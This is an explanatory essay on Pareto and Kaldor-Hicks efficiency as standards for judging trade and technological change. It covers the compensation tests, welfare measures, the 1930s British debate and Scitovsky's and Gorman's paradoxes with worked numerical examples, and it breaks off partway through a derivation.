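# Kaldor-Hicks and Pareto efficiency in judging trade and technological change

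## What do Pareto and Kaldor-Hicks efficiency mean?

Pareto efficiency and Kaldor-Hicks efficiency are two standards that economists use to judge whether a change, such as a new trade policy or a new technology, makes a society better off. The first is named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian economist, and the second after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who set it out in Britain in 1939. A change is an improvement by Pareto's standard only if nobody loses by it. The Kaldor-Hicks standard allows some people to lose, as long as the others gain enough that they could compensate them.

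Suppose a cheaper import or a new machine lowers the price of a good. The lower price is worth 100 to buyers, but the workers who made the good the old way lose their jobs and are 60 worse off. Because the workers lose, the change is not a Pareto improvement. But the buyers could pay the workers 60 and still be 40 ahead, so it is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement. If the buyers actually pay, and the payment costs nothing to arrange, any sum from 60 to 100 makes the change a Pareto improvement, because neither side loses and at least one gains. A payment of 80, for example, leaves each side 20 better off.

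A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A situation is Pareto efficient if no Pareto improvement is possible from it. A Kaldor-Hicks improvement is a change whose gainers could fully compensate its losers and still be better off, whether or not they do so. A change passes the compensation test if it is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement. "Gainers" and "losers" here mean the people whom the change leaves better or worse off before any compensation.

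### Pareto's idea

Pareto wanted to assess the welfare of a whole society without making interpersonal comparisons, which are judgements that one person's gain in well-being is larger or smaller than another's loss. *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto* (Mornati, 2013) follows the idea through several versions. In the first, from 1894, Pareto added up everyone's satisfaction. The economists Maffeo Pantaleoni and Enrico Barone objected that the satisfactions of different people are not the same kind of quantity. Pareto then converted each person's gain or loss into an amount of a single good, which can be added, and observed that the gainers could compensate the losers as long as the total was positive. By 1906 he had, in substance, the definition that textbooks still use, that society is at a maximum when any small movement benefits some people and harms others.

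Pareto's 1894 argument resembles the test Kaldor proposed 45 years later, and some historians have credited Pareto with that test. Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999), in *Pareto's compensation principle*, disagree. On their reading, Pareto held in the same article that compensation should count in economic policy only if it is actually paid.

A Pareto efficient situation can be very unequal. Suppose Ann and Ben share 100 loaves, and both always want more bread. If Ann has all 100, the situation is efficient, since nobody can give Ben a slice without taking it from Ann. An even split is also efficient, as is every other division that leaves no bread over. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, wrote of "an indefinite number of different possible optima", which differ in how they distribute wealth. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell had already complained, in a passage quoted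 in the HET Website's *The Paretian System*, that a market may reach Pareto's maximum without the result being socially satisfactory. Pareto himself started out hoping to prove the superiority of free competition but, as Mornati shows, concluded that pure economics gives no basis for choosing between private property and collectivism.

A move from an inefficient situation to an efficient one can also harm someone. Suppose 20 of the 100 loaves go stale every day, and Ann and Ben eat 40 each. Under a new arrangement no loaves are wasted, but Ann gets 90 and Ben gets 10, so Ben loses 30. Hicks notes in a footnote that from any inefficient start, some efficient situations can be reached without harming anyone (here, those in which each person gets at least 40 loaves), but many others cannot. The move to 90 and 10 does pass the compensation test, because Ann could give Ben 30 loaves and still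 have 60, which is more than the 40 she started with.

### Why Pareto's standard settles little

Hicks explained efficiency with a case of trade between two regions. To use our own numbers, suppose the north must give up three bolts of cloth to grow one more tonne of wheat, while the south must give up only one. If the south grows a tonne more and the north a tonne less, together they have the same amount of wheat as before and two more bolts of cloth. Such gains remain possible until both regions would give up the same amount of cloth for an extra tonne of wheat.

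In principle, everyone could have more. In a market economy, though, the rearrangement happens through prices, and the north's wheat growers now have to compete with cheap southern wheat. Hicks pointed out that whenever a price changes, either the buyers or the sellers gain at the other group's expense. He concluded that no simple economic reform can meet Pareto's standard as it stands. Inventions raise the same problem, because a machine that makes shoes cheaper also lowers what a shoemaker can charge.

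Pareto's standard leaves such changes unranked rather than condemning them. Letting the import in is not a Pareto improvement, because the workers lose, and neither is shutting it out again, because the buyers would lose. Roy Harrod pressed this difficulty on his fellow economists in 1938, using the repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on grain, as his example. The compensation test leaves far fewer pairs of policies unranked. In its usual money form, it ranks any two policies unless the gains and losses between them cancel exactly, as Lozada (2021) concedes while attacking the test in *The Uselessness of Cost-Benefit/Kaldor-Hicks Evaluations in a General Framework*.

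### Two versions of the compensation test

A change passes Kaldor's test if, after it has happened, the gainers could compensate every loser in full and still be better off. Kaldor considered whether they should pay "a political question" on which economists had no special authority. Hicks adopted the same test later in 1939, describing a reform that would allow compensation "and which will yet show a net advantage".

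Later writers credit Hicks with a second version of the test, although his 1939 article has only Kaldor's. In the second version, a change passes if the losers could not bribe the gainers beforehand to forgo it. In the example, the workers would pay at most 60 to keep the import out, and the buyers would want at least 100 to do without it. No bribe can work, so the change passes both versions.

Kaldor's and Hicks's versions can give different results because people often cannot pay as much to prevent a loss as they would demand for accepting it. According to Lozada, Kaldor's version compares what the gainers are willing and able to pay with what the losers would accept, while Hicks's compares what the gainers would accept with what the losers are willing and able to pay. Suppose an import is worth 50 to buyers, whether measured by what they would pay for it or by what they would accept to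 go without it. The workers would need 60 to accept the import, but they have few savings and could raise only 40 to stop it. The import fails Kaldor's version because the buyers cannot cover the 60, but it passes Hicks's because the workers cannot match the 50. In effect, Kaldor's version gives the workers a claim to the old situation, while Hicks's gives the buyers a claim to the new one.

### The utility frontier and lump-sum transfers

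Economists often draw this on a graph with Ann's well-being along the bottom and Ben's up the side. In each situation, with or without the import, redistributing the available goods could produce many combinations of well-being for the two. The utility frontier is the outer edge of this set of combinations. It slopes downwards because Ann can gain along it only at Ben's expense. The French economist Maurice Allais introduced the idea in 1943, and the American Paul Samuelson independently drew the curve in 1950.

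The scales on such a graph show only order. Ann prefers points further to the right, but the distance between points has no meaning and can't be compared with a distance on Ben's scale. Both versions of the test need only this order. A change passes Kaldor's version if the starting point lies inside the new situation's frontier, because redistribution after the change could then make both people better off than they were at the start. It passes Hicks's version if the new point does not lie inside the old frontier, because then no redistribution of what existed before could have made both people better off than they are at the new point. If the two frontiers cross, the test can approve a change and then approve its reversal.

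Movement along a frontier assumes redistribution through lump-sum transfers, which are taxes or payments that nobody can change by acting differently and that therefore distort no choice. Blaug (2007), in *The Fundamental Theorems of Modern Welfare Economics, Historically Contemplated*, traces the idea to a 1938 article in which Harold Hotelling looked for a way to cover the deficits of natural monopolies, industries such as railways where one firm can serve the market most cheaply. Hotelling thought that taxes on land rent, inheritances and even annual income would qualify. Critics objected immediately, since a person can pay less income tax by working less. Blaug's example is a tax on everyone whose surname begins with a vowel, which would come close to the definition, but no electorate would tolerate it.

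The import example depends heavily on the assumption that compensation can be paid at no cost. A levy on each imported item could raise 60 for the workers, but some buyers would buy less, and part of the 100 would be lost. When transfers have a cost, at most 40 could remain after compensation.

### Putting gains and losses into money

Applying the test requires measuring the 100 and the 60. The compensating variation fits Kaldor's version of the test. It is the sum of money that would return a person to their earlier level of well-being if it were taken from or given to them after a change. The equivalent variation is the sum that would bring the person to the level of well-being they would have had with the change, if the change did not happen.

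A fall in the price of bread shows how they differ. Ann has $100 a week and always spends half of it on bread and half on other things. Bread falls from $2.50 to $1.60 a loaf, so she now buys 31.25 loaves instead of 20. Suppose we can rank her weekly baskets by multiplying the number of loaves by the dollars she spends on other things. Her old basket scores 20 × 50 = 1,000. At the new price, she could reach the same score with $80 by buying 25 loaves and spending $40 on other things. Her compensating variation is therefore $20, the amount she could give up and be no worse off than before.

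With cheap bread and her full $100 she scores 31.25 × 50 = 1,562.5. To reach that score at the old price she would need $125, enough for 25 loaves and $62.50 of other things. Her equivalent variation is therefore $25. This is the amount she would demand for going without the price cut, so it belongs to Hicks's version of the test. It is also the compensation she would need if bread went back up to $2.50. The same price change thus counts as a $20 gain when the price falls and a $25 loss when it rises. Allan Feldman remarks in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, that this result ought to disturb the reader.

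In symbols, let v(p, i) be the highest level of well-being that a person can reach at prices p with income i, and let 0 and 1 mark the situations before and after the change. The compensating variation (CV) and equivalent variation (EV) are then the sums that satisfy

v(p₁, i₁ − CV) = v(p₀, i₀)

v(p₀, i₀ + EV) = v(p₁, i₁)

Both are positive for gainers and negative for losers. In practice, a change passes Kaldor's test if everyone's compensating variations add up to more than zero. For the import, the total is 100 − 60 = 40. Governments use this sum in cost-benefit analysis to weigh projects such as roads and dams.

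Analysts rarely observe compensating variations directly, so they usually use the demand curve to estimate consumers' surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid for a good and what they do pay. For Ann's bread, the change in this surplus is about $22.30, which lies between the two exact measures. According to Blaug, Hicks showed in the 1940s that the approximation is good when a price change has little effect on people's purchasing power.

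Adding up gains and losses is less reliable than measuring them. Feldman lists the conditions that guarantee a consistent total, and the main one for practical work is that the change leaves relative prices unchanged. That assumption is reasonable for a footbridge but poor for a tariff or an invention that matters because it changes prices. The total also gives each dollar the same weight, whoever gains or loses it.

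The textbook case against tariffs is a sum of the same kind. Glick and Lozada (2025), in *The Flawed Welfare Foundations of Pro-Free Trade Arguments*, take the version in the introductory textbook by Samuelson and William Nordhaus, where removing a tariff raises purchases from 250 units to 300 and cuts domestic output from 150 to 100. If the tariff is $1 a unit and the supply and demand curves are straight lines, the accounts look like this:

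| Group | Gain or loss when the tariff goes |
|---|---|
| Consumers | +$275 |
| Domestic firms | −$125 |
| Government (lost tariff revenue) | −$100 |
| Total | +$50 |

Consumers could compensate the firms and the government for their losses and still be $50 better off. Under the Kaldor-Hicks standard, the tariff should be removed even if consumers pay no compensation. Glick and Lozada object that the diagram covers only the market for the product, so it omits the earnings of workers who lose their jobs. The omission is harmless if those workers soon find equally good jobs. If they do not, and their losses exceed $50, removing the tariff fails the compensation test.

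## Why approve a change when the losers are not paid?

The argument for removing a tariff even if nobody compensates the losers came out of a dispute among British economists in the 1930s. They disagreed about whether economics could compare one person's satisfaction with another's, and therefore whether economists could recommend any policy that hurts someone.

### Robbins, Harrod and the Corn Laws

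The standard work on welfare at the time was Arthur Cecil Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). In a passage Scarantino quotes in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, Pigou defined a community's economic welfare as the satisfactions people get from national income minus the dissatisfactions of producing it. Calculating this requires adding up the satisfactions of different people. Lionel Robbins, a professor at the London School of Economics, objected that science offers no way to do so.

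Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, attacked a popular argument for redistribution. According to this argument, people value an extra pound less the more income they have, so moving a pound from a rich man to a poor one must raise total satisfaction. Robbins accepted that a person values each further unit of a good less than the one before. But that only ranks one person's options, and the argument depends on comparing the satisfaction of two people.

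If two observers disagree about which of two goods A prefers, they can ask A or watch what A buys. But asking can't settle whether A enjoys £1,000 more than B enjoys £2,000, because each may claim the greater satisfaction. Testing their bloodstreams, Robbins wrote, would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction". He was still happy to assume, as a convention, that people in similar circumstances have equal capacities for satisfaction, and he didn't conclude that the rich should keep their money. But no evidence could refute a member of a high caste who insisted that his caste enjoyed its income ten times as much as a lower caste enjoyed its own.

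Several critics thought Robbins had set the standard of proof too high. According to Scarantino, the reviewer Fraser answered that uncertainty of this kind affects all social relations, and Hutchison argued in 1938 that observers could in principle define comparisons of utility between people by how they react to stimuli. Ng still defends such comparisons in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, using a unit taken from the economist Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice.

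Harrod saw that the objection applied to more than taxes on the rich. The repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846 made bread cheaper and hurt landlords, and economists had long counted it as a gain for the country. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Harrod pointed out that they could say so only if they treated everyone affected as equal in some sense. He chose to keep such comparisons. Without them, according to *Optimum saving and growth* (Boianovsky 2015), economists would have to give up welfare economics and their role in policy.

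In his 1938 reply to Harrod, later reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Robbins called the practical implications of their differences slender. Atkinson's *Economics as a Moral Science* reports that in politics Robbins followed what he called "provisional utilitarianism". He counted each person as one and looked for the course that would bring the greatest happiness. He could therefore approve of repeal, as Harrod did, but not as a scientific conclusion.

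### Kaldor's answer and Hicks's conditions

Kaldor had studied under Robbins, and Hicks had taught in the same department. Both accepted that comparing different people's satisfactions was unscientific, but neither wanted to give up policy advice. In a short note of September 1939, Kaldor proposed a way to keep giving it, using the repeal of the Corn Laws as his example. After repeal, the government could tax the people whose incomes had risen and compensate the landlords for their losses. Everyone would then have the same money income as before, and cheaper bread. Kaldor thought this possibility allowed an economist to call repeal a gain in efficiency without making such comparisons. In the passage reprinted in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, he calls it "quite sufficient" to show that full compensation is possible, and he treats whether to pay it as a political question.

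Hicks gave a fuller argument that December. He compared judging an economy by everyone's satisfactions to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. Investigators can substitute their own thermometer, which Hicks considered the way of the prophet, not the economist. They can also combine the readings, as Pigou did, but then they have to choose weights, and equal weights are only one option among many. Kaldor's method requires neither step, because it identifies changes that, with suitable payments, would leave some people more satisfied and no one less satisfied.

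Hicks was uneasy about the people who went unpaid. He wrote that reforms had usually gone through amid clashing interests and without compensation, so that progress had "accumulated a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name". But he didn't argue that losers should always be compensated, because compensation is a matter of distribution, on which interests conflict, and he saw no principle that everyone could accept. An economist might be content to leave some losers unpaid, either because they deserve little consideration or because they ran a risk they should have allowed for. In other cases the economist would find the result deplorable and reject an efficient reform because of it. Hicks feared that economists who did this could easily go on to judge every measure by its distributive justice and ignore efficiency.

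Hicks's remedy was to consider each reform together with a compensation measure that would leave distribution roughly as it was. Almost any such measure, such as a change in taxes, affects production, and Hicks wanted economists to count that loss against the reform. If the import is worth 100 to buyers and costs workers 60, and the taxes that pay the workers waste 15, the package still gains 25. If the import were worth only 70, it would pass the ordinary compensation test by 10, but the package would lose 5, and Hicks advised economists to withhold approval in such cases. He expected them to have to reject many measures with small gains for this reason.

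Hicks gave a similar warning about closing redundant firms. He said economists should be very sure, before recommending closure, that the workers and equipment will move to more productive uses, and he doubted that they always would. All this makes his 1939 paper stricter than the standard that now carries his name. The textbook tariff calculation, for example, doesn't deduct the cost of paying the losers.

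In a footnote, Hicks treats inventions differently. He describes the "typical hard-boiled attitude" as refusing all compensation because people ought to have allowed for the risk. He sees some merit in this argument because foresight matters for efficiency, and he thinks it "probably a decisive consideration" for ordinary changes that raise productivity, such as inventions. But he adds that treating it as decisive everywhere would seriously weaken the case for pursuing efficiency in other ways.

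Taken together, Hicks's main text and footnote imply that economists should at least plan compensation for those who lose from the repeal of a tariff, while those who lose from a new machine probably bear their own losses. His only reason for the difference is foresight, which is a weak reason in the case of workers who could not have foreseen the machine when they learned their trade.

### Do gains and losses even out?

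In a 1941 paper on consumers' surplus, Hicks gave another reason for approving a change without paying the losers. He argued that if a community made every change that passed the test and no others, almost everyone would probably be better off after enough time, since people who lose from one change can gain from later ones.

People who lose from one change can still come out ahead over many. Suppose each change leaves half of the population $100 better off and the other half $60 worse off, and a new coin toss decides each person's half for each change. The average gain is $20 per person per change. Someone who gains from k out of n changes has a net gain of 100k − 60(n − k) dollars, so they come out ahead only if k is more than three-eighths of n.

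| Number of changes | Average gain per person | People worse off than at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | 50% |
| 10 | $200 | 17% |
| 40 | $800 | 4% |
| 100 | $2,000 | 0.6% |

Hicks was right, then, if there are many independent changes of similar size, but he might not be if there are only a few. After three changes, half the population is still behind, because one gain of $100 doesn't cover two losses of $60.

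If the same half of the population loses every time, the average gain after 40 changes is still $800, but each winner is $4,000 ahead and each loser is $2,400 behind, and the gap widens with each further change.

The defence can fail even if everyone sometimes gains. Suppose each gain is $100 and each loss is $60, and half the population gains from 70% of changes while the other half gains from 30%. Members of the second group lose an average of $12 per change (0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60). About 81% of them are worse off after 40 changes, and about 95% after 100. Repetition brings each person's average result closer to the average for their group, so if that average is a loss, more changes make an overall loss more likely.

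Losses could easily cluster in this way. A worker displaced from one routine job often has the skills for another routine job, and a town that depends on one industry has few other ways to gain. The compensation test may add to the clustering, because poorer people can pay less for changes that favour them. *Welfare Economics* credits Radomysler (1946) with the objection that constant use of the test might reduce the purchasing power of the poorer parts of the community. *A Neoclassical Theory of Use Value and its application to Social Decision-Making* (Lozada, 2024) also finds that decisions made using Kaldor's version of the test can impoverish one of the parties.

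Chapman, in *Social Consensus and the Value of Efficiency in Economic Analysis of Law*, describes a case in which losses rotate evenly and everyone still ends up worse off. Three people make three contracts in turn. Each contract benefits the two who sign it and takes business from the third, so everyone gains twice and loses once. If each person's single loss outweighs the two gains, all three would prefer the starting point. Chapman counts each contract as a Kaldor-Hicks improvement because the winning competitor was prepared to pay more than the loser. The example requires people's valuations to shift along the way. If each person put a fixed dollar value on every situation, three changes that each produced a net gain couldn't leave all three people worse off.

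Someone who argues that gains and losses even out over many changes can reply that most changes spread small gains widely, so nearly everyone gains from nearly all of them. But those gains may not make up for one large loss. Forty price cuts that each save a worker $50 a year save $2,000 a year in total. If that worker also falls from a job paying $50,000 a year to one paying $35,000, the worker is still $13,000 a year behind.

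### Leaving distribution to the tax system

Individual policies may not need to be fair if taxes can correct the overall distribution. The law and economics scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made the best-known argument of this kind in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income* (1994). Suppose courts made richer drivers pay higher damages for the same accident. Drivers who earned more could then expect to pay more in damages, so the rule would discourage work about as much as an income tax that redistributed the same amount. It would also make rich drivers too cautious and poor ones too careless, which the tax would not do.

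Similar reasoning applies to a tariff that protects domestic firms. In the textbook example, removing the tariff gains consumers $275 and costs the firms and the government $225 together. Keeping it therefore costs consumers $275 to provide the firms and the government with $225. The government could raise the same $225 by taxing consumers directly, and consumers would lose less as long as collecting the tax wasted under $50.

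The comparison is between a tariff and a tax that replaces it. A transfer would have been cheaper, but that doesn't help someone who loses the tariff and gets no transfer. Harrod raised a related difficulty in the 1960s, calling himself "an unrepentant believer" in interpersonal comparisons. Part of his reason, according to Boianovsky, was that the compensation principle can't be applied where a change alters the distribution of income and paying compensation is impracticable.

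Defenders of the test reply that elected legislatures should decide questions of distribution. If legislatures choose not to redistribute, judges and trade officials have no mandate to do so by keeping inefficient rules. This division of labour is reasonable if legislatures do consider who has lost and respond. If they don't, the efficient rule has to be judged by its effects when the losers are not compensated.

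Income taxes are also a poor way to compensate particular people. Suppose two workers each earn $40,000, but one earned $60,000 until a factory closed. An income tax treats them alike. Kaplow and Shavell can accept this because they argue in *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002) that policy should depend only on people's well-being. On that view, the laid-off worker has no special claim over the one who always earned $40,000. They can thus justify combining efficient rules with redistribution to the poor, but they give up the aim of compensating losers in full.

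### Vetoes and bad bets

Other defenders argue that a duty to compensate would do harm. George Stigler objected in 1943 that if every change had to leave everyone better off, society would have to pension off its criminals. *Welfare Economics* answers that the question of compensation arises only where the law is neutral between the parties. The law already rejects a thief's claim to go on stealing, so a thief who has to stop is owed nothing. That reason does not apply to honest workers who lose their jobs to an import.

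A more practical worry is that losers could block good changes. Suppose the workers' loss of 60 is split evenly among 60 people, who must all consent to the import. After paying everyone in full, the buyers would have 40 left, and the last worker to agree could demand nearly all of it. If several workers try this, the deal fails.

The libertarian writer de Jasay, in *When Is a Change a Good Thing?*, draws the opposite lesson from voluntary deals. He imagines a dam that would flood the fields of a farming valley and supply power to the towns. If the townspeople's gains exceeded the farmers' losses, an entrepreneur could buy the land, build the dam and leave everyone at least as well off. He concludes that those who want the state to impose the dam should explain why the obstacles that stopped the private deal won't also stop the state.

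Chapman illustrates obstacles of this kind with the example of a factory that pollutes a stream. The factory would gladly buy bottled water for the people downstream, and they would gladly accept it. But the factory has to find them all, bargain with each one and enforce the agreements, which may cost more than the deal is worth. A court can avoid the bargaining by allowing the pollution, but the people downstream then have to buy the water themselves.

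The difficulty of bargaining with the losers is a much stronger reason to proceed without their consent than to deny them compensation. Governments that build dams, for example, often take the land by compulsory purchase, which pays farmers for their fields but doesn't let them refuse to sell. A similar scheme for people who lose earnings to imports or machines would be harder to run, because lost earnings are harder to value than fields and claimants have a strong incentive to exaggerate them.

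Compensation can also encourage people to take bad risks. Suppose weaving by hand pays 55 a year, with a one-in-four chance that a new machine will cut this to 20. Another trade pays a safe 50. Weaving pays 46.25 on average (0.75 × 55 + 0.25 × 20), so workers who care only about average earnings choose the safe trade. If the government promises full compensation, they would earn 55 from weaving whatever happens, so they all become weavers. Each weaver then produces 3.75 less on average than in the safe trade, and taxpayers pay an average of 8.75 per weaver.

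The example counts against full compensation but doesn't rule out partial compensation. If the government covered two-fifths of a weaver's loss, weaving would be worth 49.75, and workers would still choose the safe trade. The argument also assumes that workers know the odds when they choose. A weaver who trained thirty years before anyone imagined the machine didn't make a bad bet. A payment that nobody expected can't have influenced that choice, although it may lead others to expect one next time.

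### Wealth as the goal

In the defences so far, efficiency is a means to people's well-being. The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, author of *Economic Analysis of Law* (1973), went further and proposed wealth maximisation as a goal for the law. "Wealth" means the total value of what people have, measured by what they would pay for it or accept to give it up. On this view, an unpaid loss does not count against an efficient change, because a payment from gainers to losers would not change the total.

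Chapman objects that wealth and well-being can move in opposite directions. He imagines a cold, hungry person who trades a warm jacket for food with a buyer who is neither cold nor hungry. The jacket goes to the person who needs it less, but both are better off because the food more than makes up for the owner's loss. If a court instead gave the jacket to the buyer without compensation, because the buyer was willing to pay more for it, the first owner would be colder and still hungry. Total wealth would rise, but total well-being could well fall.

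The philosopher Ronald Dworkin used a similar example in *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980). A poor man would sell a book for $2, and a rich man would pay $3 for it. If a tyrant takes the book and gives it to the rich man, society is $1 wealthier, but Dworkin saw nothing good in that. In a working paper on law and economics, Glick and Lozada claim that every definition of an efficiency improvement in economics favours wealthy people and firms.

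Posner replied partly by appealing to consent. He argued that people who benefit from living under wealth-maximising rules have in effect agreed to the occasional loss, just as people who buy a lottery ticket accept that they may lose. But a weaver, unlike a ticket buyer, is not given the choice to decline the risk. Daniel Pi and Francesco Parisi, who defended Posner in 2023, rely on a hypothetical choice, arguing that a risk-neutral person who didn't know their own place in society would choose to maximise wealth. A risk-neutral person cares only about averages, and so would stake a livelihood on a coin toss at slightly favourable odds, which most people would refuse to do.

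In 1985 Posner also argued that rules which increase total resources tend, in the long run, to promote welfare and fit common moral intuitions. This is more plausible than the claim that wealth matters in itself, but it again treats wealth as a means. The argument therefore depends on how widely the gains spread, as does the argument that gains and losses even out.

### Sen's dilemma and Little's critique

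The economist Amartya Sen argued that the compensation test is either redundant or unconvincing. It is redundant if the gainers do pay the losers, because the change and the payment together are already a Pareto improvement. If they don't pay, the test is unconvincing because the losers, who may be among the poorest, get nothing from the fact that someone could have compensated them.

Hicks's use of the test avoids the first half of the dilemma, because it helps a government to know, before deciding anything, whether the gains are large enough to cover the losses. If they aren't, there is no point in designing a compensation scheme. The second half is harder to avoid, because anyone who wants to go ahead without payment needs a reason beyond the test, such as the four above.

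Ian Little argued in 1950 that the test also fails to keep values out of economics. According to de Jasay, Little's point was that Kaldor and Hicks had offered a definition of a good change and called it a test. Economists can define a change as "efficient" if the winners could compensate the losers. But if they recommend a change because it is efficient in this sense, they assume that society ought to pursue such changes, which is a value judgement.

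Robbins had made a similar point in 1932, writing that even if economists could prove that a policy increased total satisfaction, it would not follow that anyone ought to carry it out. Scarantino thinks that Robbins helped to obscure this point. In his *Essay* he had called interpersonal comparisons a matter of convention, but in the preface to the second edition he called them judgements of value. Kaldor and Hicks then wrongly assumed that a policy which needed no comparisons would be free of values. By 1959 Robbins considered the literature on compensation largely wasted effort. In a 1978 survey, Chipman and Moore concluded that the new welfare economics "must be considered a failure" when measured against its aim of giving advice without value judgements.

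Economists kept using the method anyway. In his 2003 presidential address to the American Economic Association, Robert Lucas presented the sum of compensations as the way to evaluate a policy that affects many different people. Atkinson quotes the passage and remarks that Lucas seems to have found this self-evident. He objects that the sum does not account for how the gains are distributed, and that people may reasonably judge a policy by other standards, such as liberty or the position of the worst off.

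Little proposed making the value judgement openly. He would approve a change only if it passed a compensation test and led to a satisfactory distribution of welfare. Suppose the import comes in, with a net gain of 40, and nobody compensates the workers. Under Little's rule, someone who wants less inequality could approve of the import if the buyers are poor and the workers comfortable, but reject it for the same net gain if the workers are the poor ones.

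## Can the compensation test contradict itself?

Besides the moral objections to leaving losers unpaid, the compensation test has a logical fault. In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that after a change passes the test and is made, reversing it can pass too. A government that followed the test would then have grounds to adopt a policy, repeal it and adopt it again.

### Scitovsky's reversal

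Suppose Adam and Eve consume only bread and cloth. Adam's well-being is 2 × bread + cloth, and Eve's is bread + 2 × cloth, so he favours bread and she favours cloth. As before, these numbers serve only to rank each person's own baskets. State X has 10 units of bread and 5 of cloth, and state Y has 5 of bread and 10 of cloth.

| Situation | Adam has | Eve has | Adam's well-being | Eve's well-being |
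|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 bread | 8 bread, 5 cloth | 4 | 18 |
| Y | 5 bread, 8 cloth | 2 cloth | 18 | 4 |
| Y, if Adam compensated Eve | 3 bread | 2 bread, 10 cloth | 6 | 22 |
| X, if Eve compensated Adam | 10 bread, 2 cloth | 3 cloth | 22 | 6 |

A move from X to Y hurts Eve, but Adam could then give her 2 bread and 8 cloth, which would leave both of them better off than in X, so the move passes the compensation test. Suppose it goes ahead and Adam gives her nothing. Someone proposes going back to X, which would hurt Adam. Eve could then give him 8 bread and 2 cloth, which would leave both of them better off than in Y, so the move back also passes the test.

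The test contradicts itself here because neither collection of goods is better for every way of dividing it. Y's goods include more cloth, so they are better when Eve is rich, while X's are better when Adam is rich. But Eve is rich in X and Adam is rich in Y, so in each state the rich person's favourite good is scarce and the other state's goods look better.

The two utility frontiers cross where Adam and Eve each have 13⅓. In the coordinates below, Adam's well-being comes first and Eve's second. The frontier for X's goods runs in straight lines from (0, 20) through (20, 10) to (25, 0), and the frontier for Y's goods runs from (0, 25) through (10, 20) to (20, 0). State X, at (4, 18), lies inside Y's frontier, where Eve could have 23 when Adam has 4. State Y, at (18, 4), lies inside X's frontier, where Eve could have 11 when Adam has 18.

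### Stricter tests

Scitovsky's remedy, which Allan Feldman sets out in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, was a double test that requires a change to pass both Kaldor's version and Hicks's. The move from X to Y fails Hicks's version because redistributing X's goods could have made both people better off than they are in Y. The move back fails it in the same way, so the double test does not rank X and Y.

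The double test removes the contradiction, but its result depends on how people share the goods. Suppose another state, V, has the same 5 bread and 10 cloth as Y, but Adam has all the bread and 3 cloth, and Eve has the other 7 cloth. Adam then has 13 and Eve has 14. X's goods could not match that, since giving Adam 13 would leave Eve at most 13.5. The move from X to V therefore passes the double test, while the move from X to Y fails, although both bring the same goods. Kaldor had hoped to judge production separately from distribution, but under the double test the judgement about production changes with the distribution.

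William Gorman (1955) proved in *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics* that the double test is also not transitive. One state can beat a second, and the second a third, without the first beating the third. We can see how by adding a state Z with 7 bread and 8 cloth, in which Eve has 2 cloth and Adam has everything else.

| State | Total goods | Adam's well-being | Eve's well-being |
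|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 bread, 5 cloth | 4 | 18 |
| V | 5 bread, 10 cloth | 13 | 14 |
| Z | 7 bread, 8 cloth | 20 | 4 |

The move from V to Z passes the test. Z's goods could give Adam 14 and Eve 16, which beats V, while V's goods could not give Adam 20 unless Eve had nothing. The move from X to V also passes. But a direct move from X to Z fails, because X's goods could have given Adam 22 and Eve 6, which beats Z. A government could therefore get from X to Z in two approved steps even though it could not have approved the direct move, and Eve would fall from 18 to 4.

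In 1950 Samuelson proposed a stricter criterion. He wanted the comparison to depend on "the totality of all possible positions in each situation", so that one situation counts as better only if its utility frontier lies wholly outside the other's. An economy with 10 bread and 10 cloth would beat both X and Y by this standard, however people shared the goods. The criterion is also transitive, because if frontier A lies outside B and B lies outside C, then A lies outside C. But it leaves many pairs of situations unranked, including X and Y. According to the HET Website, it also requires knowing how people would value the goods under every possible redistribution, not only the existing one.

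Samuelson mainly wanted to find out whether a rise in real national income proves that a society is better off. He concluded that such a rise does not show whether one frontier lies outside the other. Adam and Eve's economy illustrates why. With cloth at $1, bread sells for 50 cents in X, where Eve has both goods and would swap two bread for one cloth. It sells for $2 in Y, where Adam has both goods and would swap one bread for two cloth. A move from X to Y raises the value of all goods from $10 to $12.50 at X's prices, and a move from Y to X raises it from $20 to $25 at Y's prices. Each move therefore appears to make the economy 25% richer when measured at the prices before the move.

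### Gains from nothing

In practice, economists add up everyone's compensating variations instead of drawing utility frontiers. In 1974 Robin Boadway showed that this total can be positive even when a change only moves existing goods from one person to another.

Starting from X, Eve gives Adam 8 bread and 2 cloth for nothing. No new goods appear, and since both divisions are efficient, Adam could not compensate Eve and still gain. The change therefore fails the compensation test. But the gift also raises the price of bread from 50 cents to $2, because Adam is now the one with both goods. At the new prices Adam's goods are worth $22, and he could reach his old well-being of 4 with $4, so his compensating variation is +$18. Eve has 3 cloth, worth $3, and would need 9 cloth, worth $9, to get back to her old well-being of 18, so her compensating variation is −$6. The total is +$12.

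Reversing the gift brings the price of bread back down to 50 cents. Eve's compensating variation is +$6 and Adam's is −$4.50, for a total of +$1.50. By this measure, society gains both when the goods go to Adam and when they return to Eve.

Eve's old basket of 8 bread and 5 cloth would cost $21 at the new prices. The $12 is the difference between that and the $9 she would need to be just as well off by buying 9 cloth and no bread. She could never make that purchase, because the whole economy has only 5 cloth. If Adam did start paying her, she would bid for cloth, and its price would rise relative to bread long before she had 9.

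The same thing happens whenever a change redistributes a fixed stock of goods. Let p₁ be the new prices, x₀ a person's old basket, and e(p₁, u₀) the least money that would buy their old level of well-being at the new prices. Since the total stock is the same, everyone's new baskets together are worth as much at the new prices as everyone's old baskets. The compensating variations therefore add up to

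Σ CV = Σ [p₁x₀ − e(p₁, u₀)]

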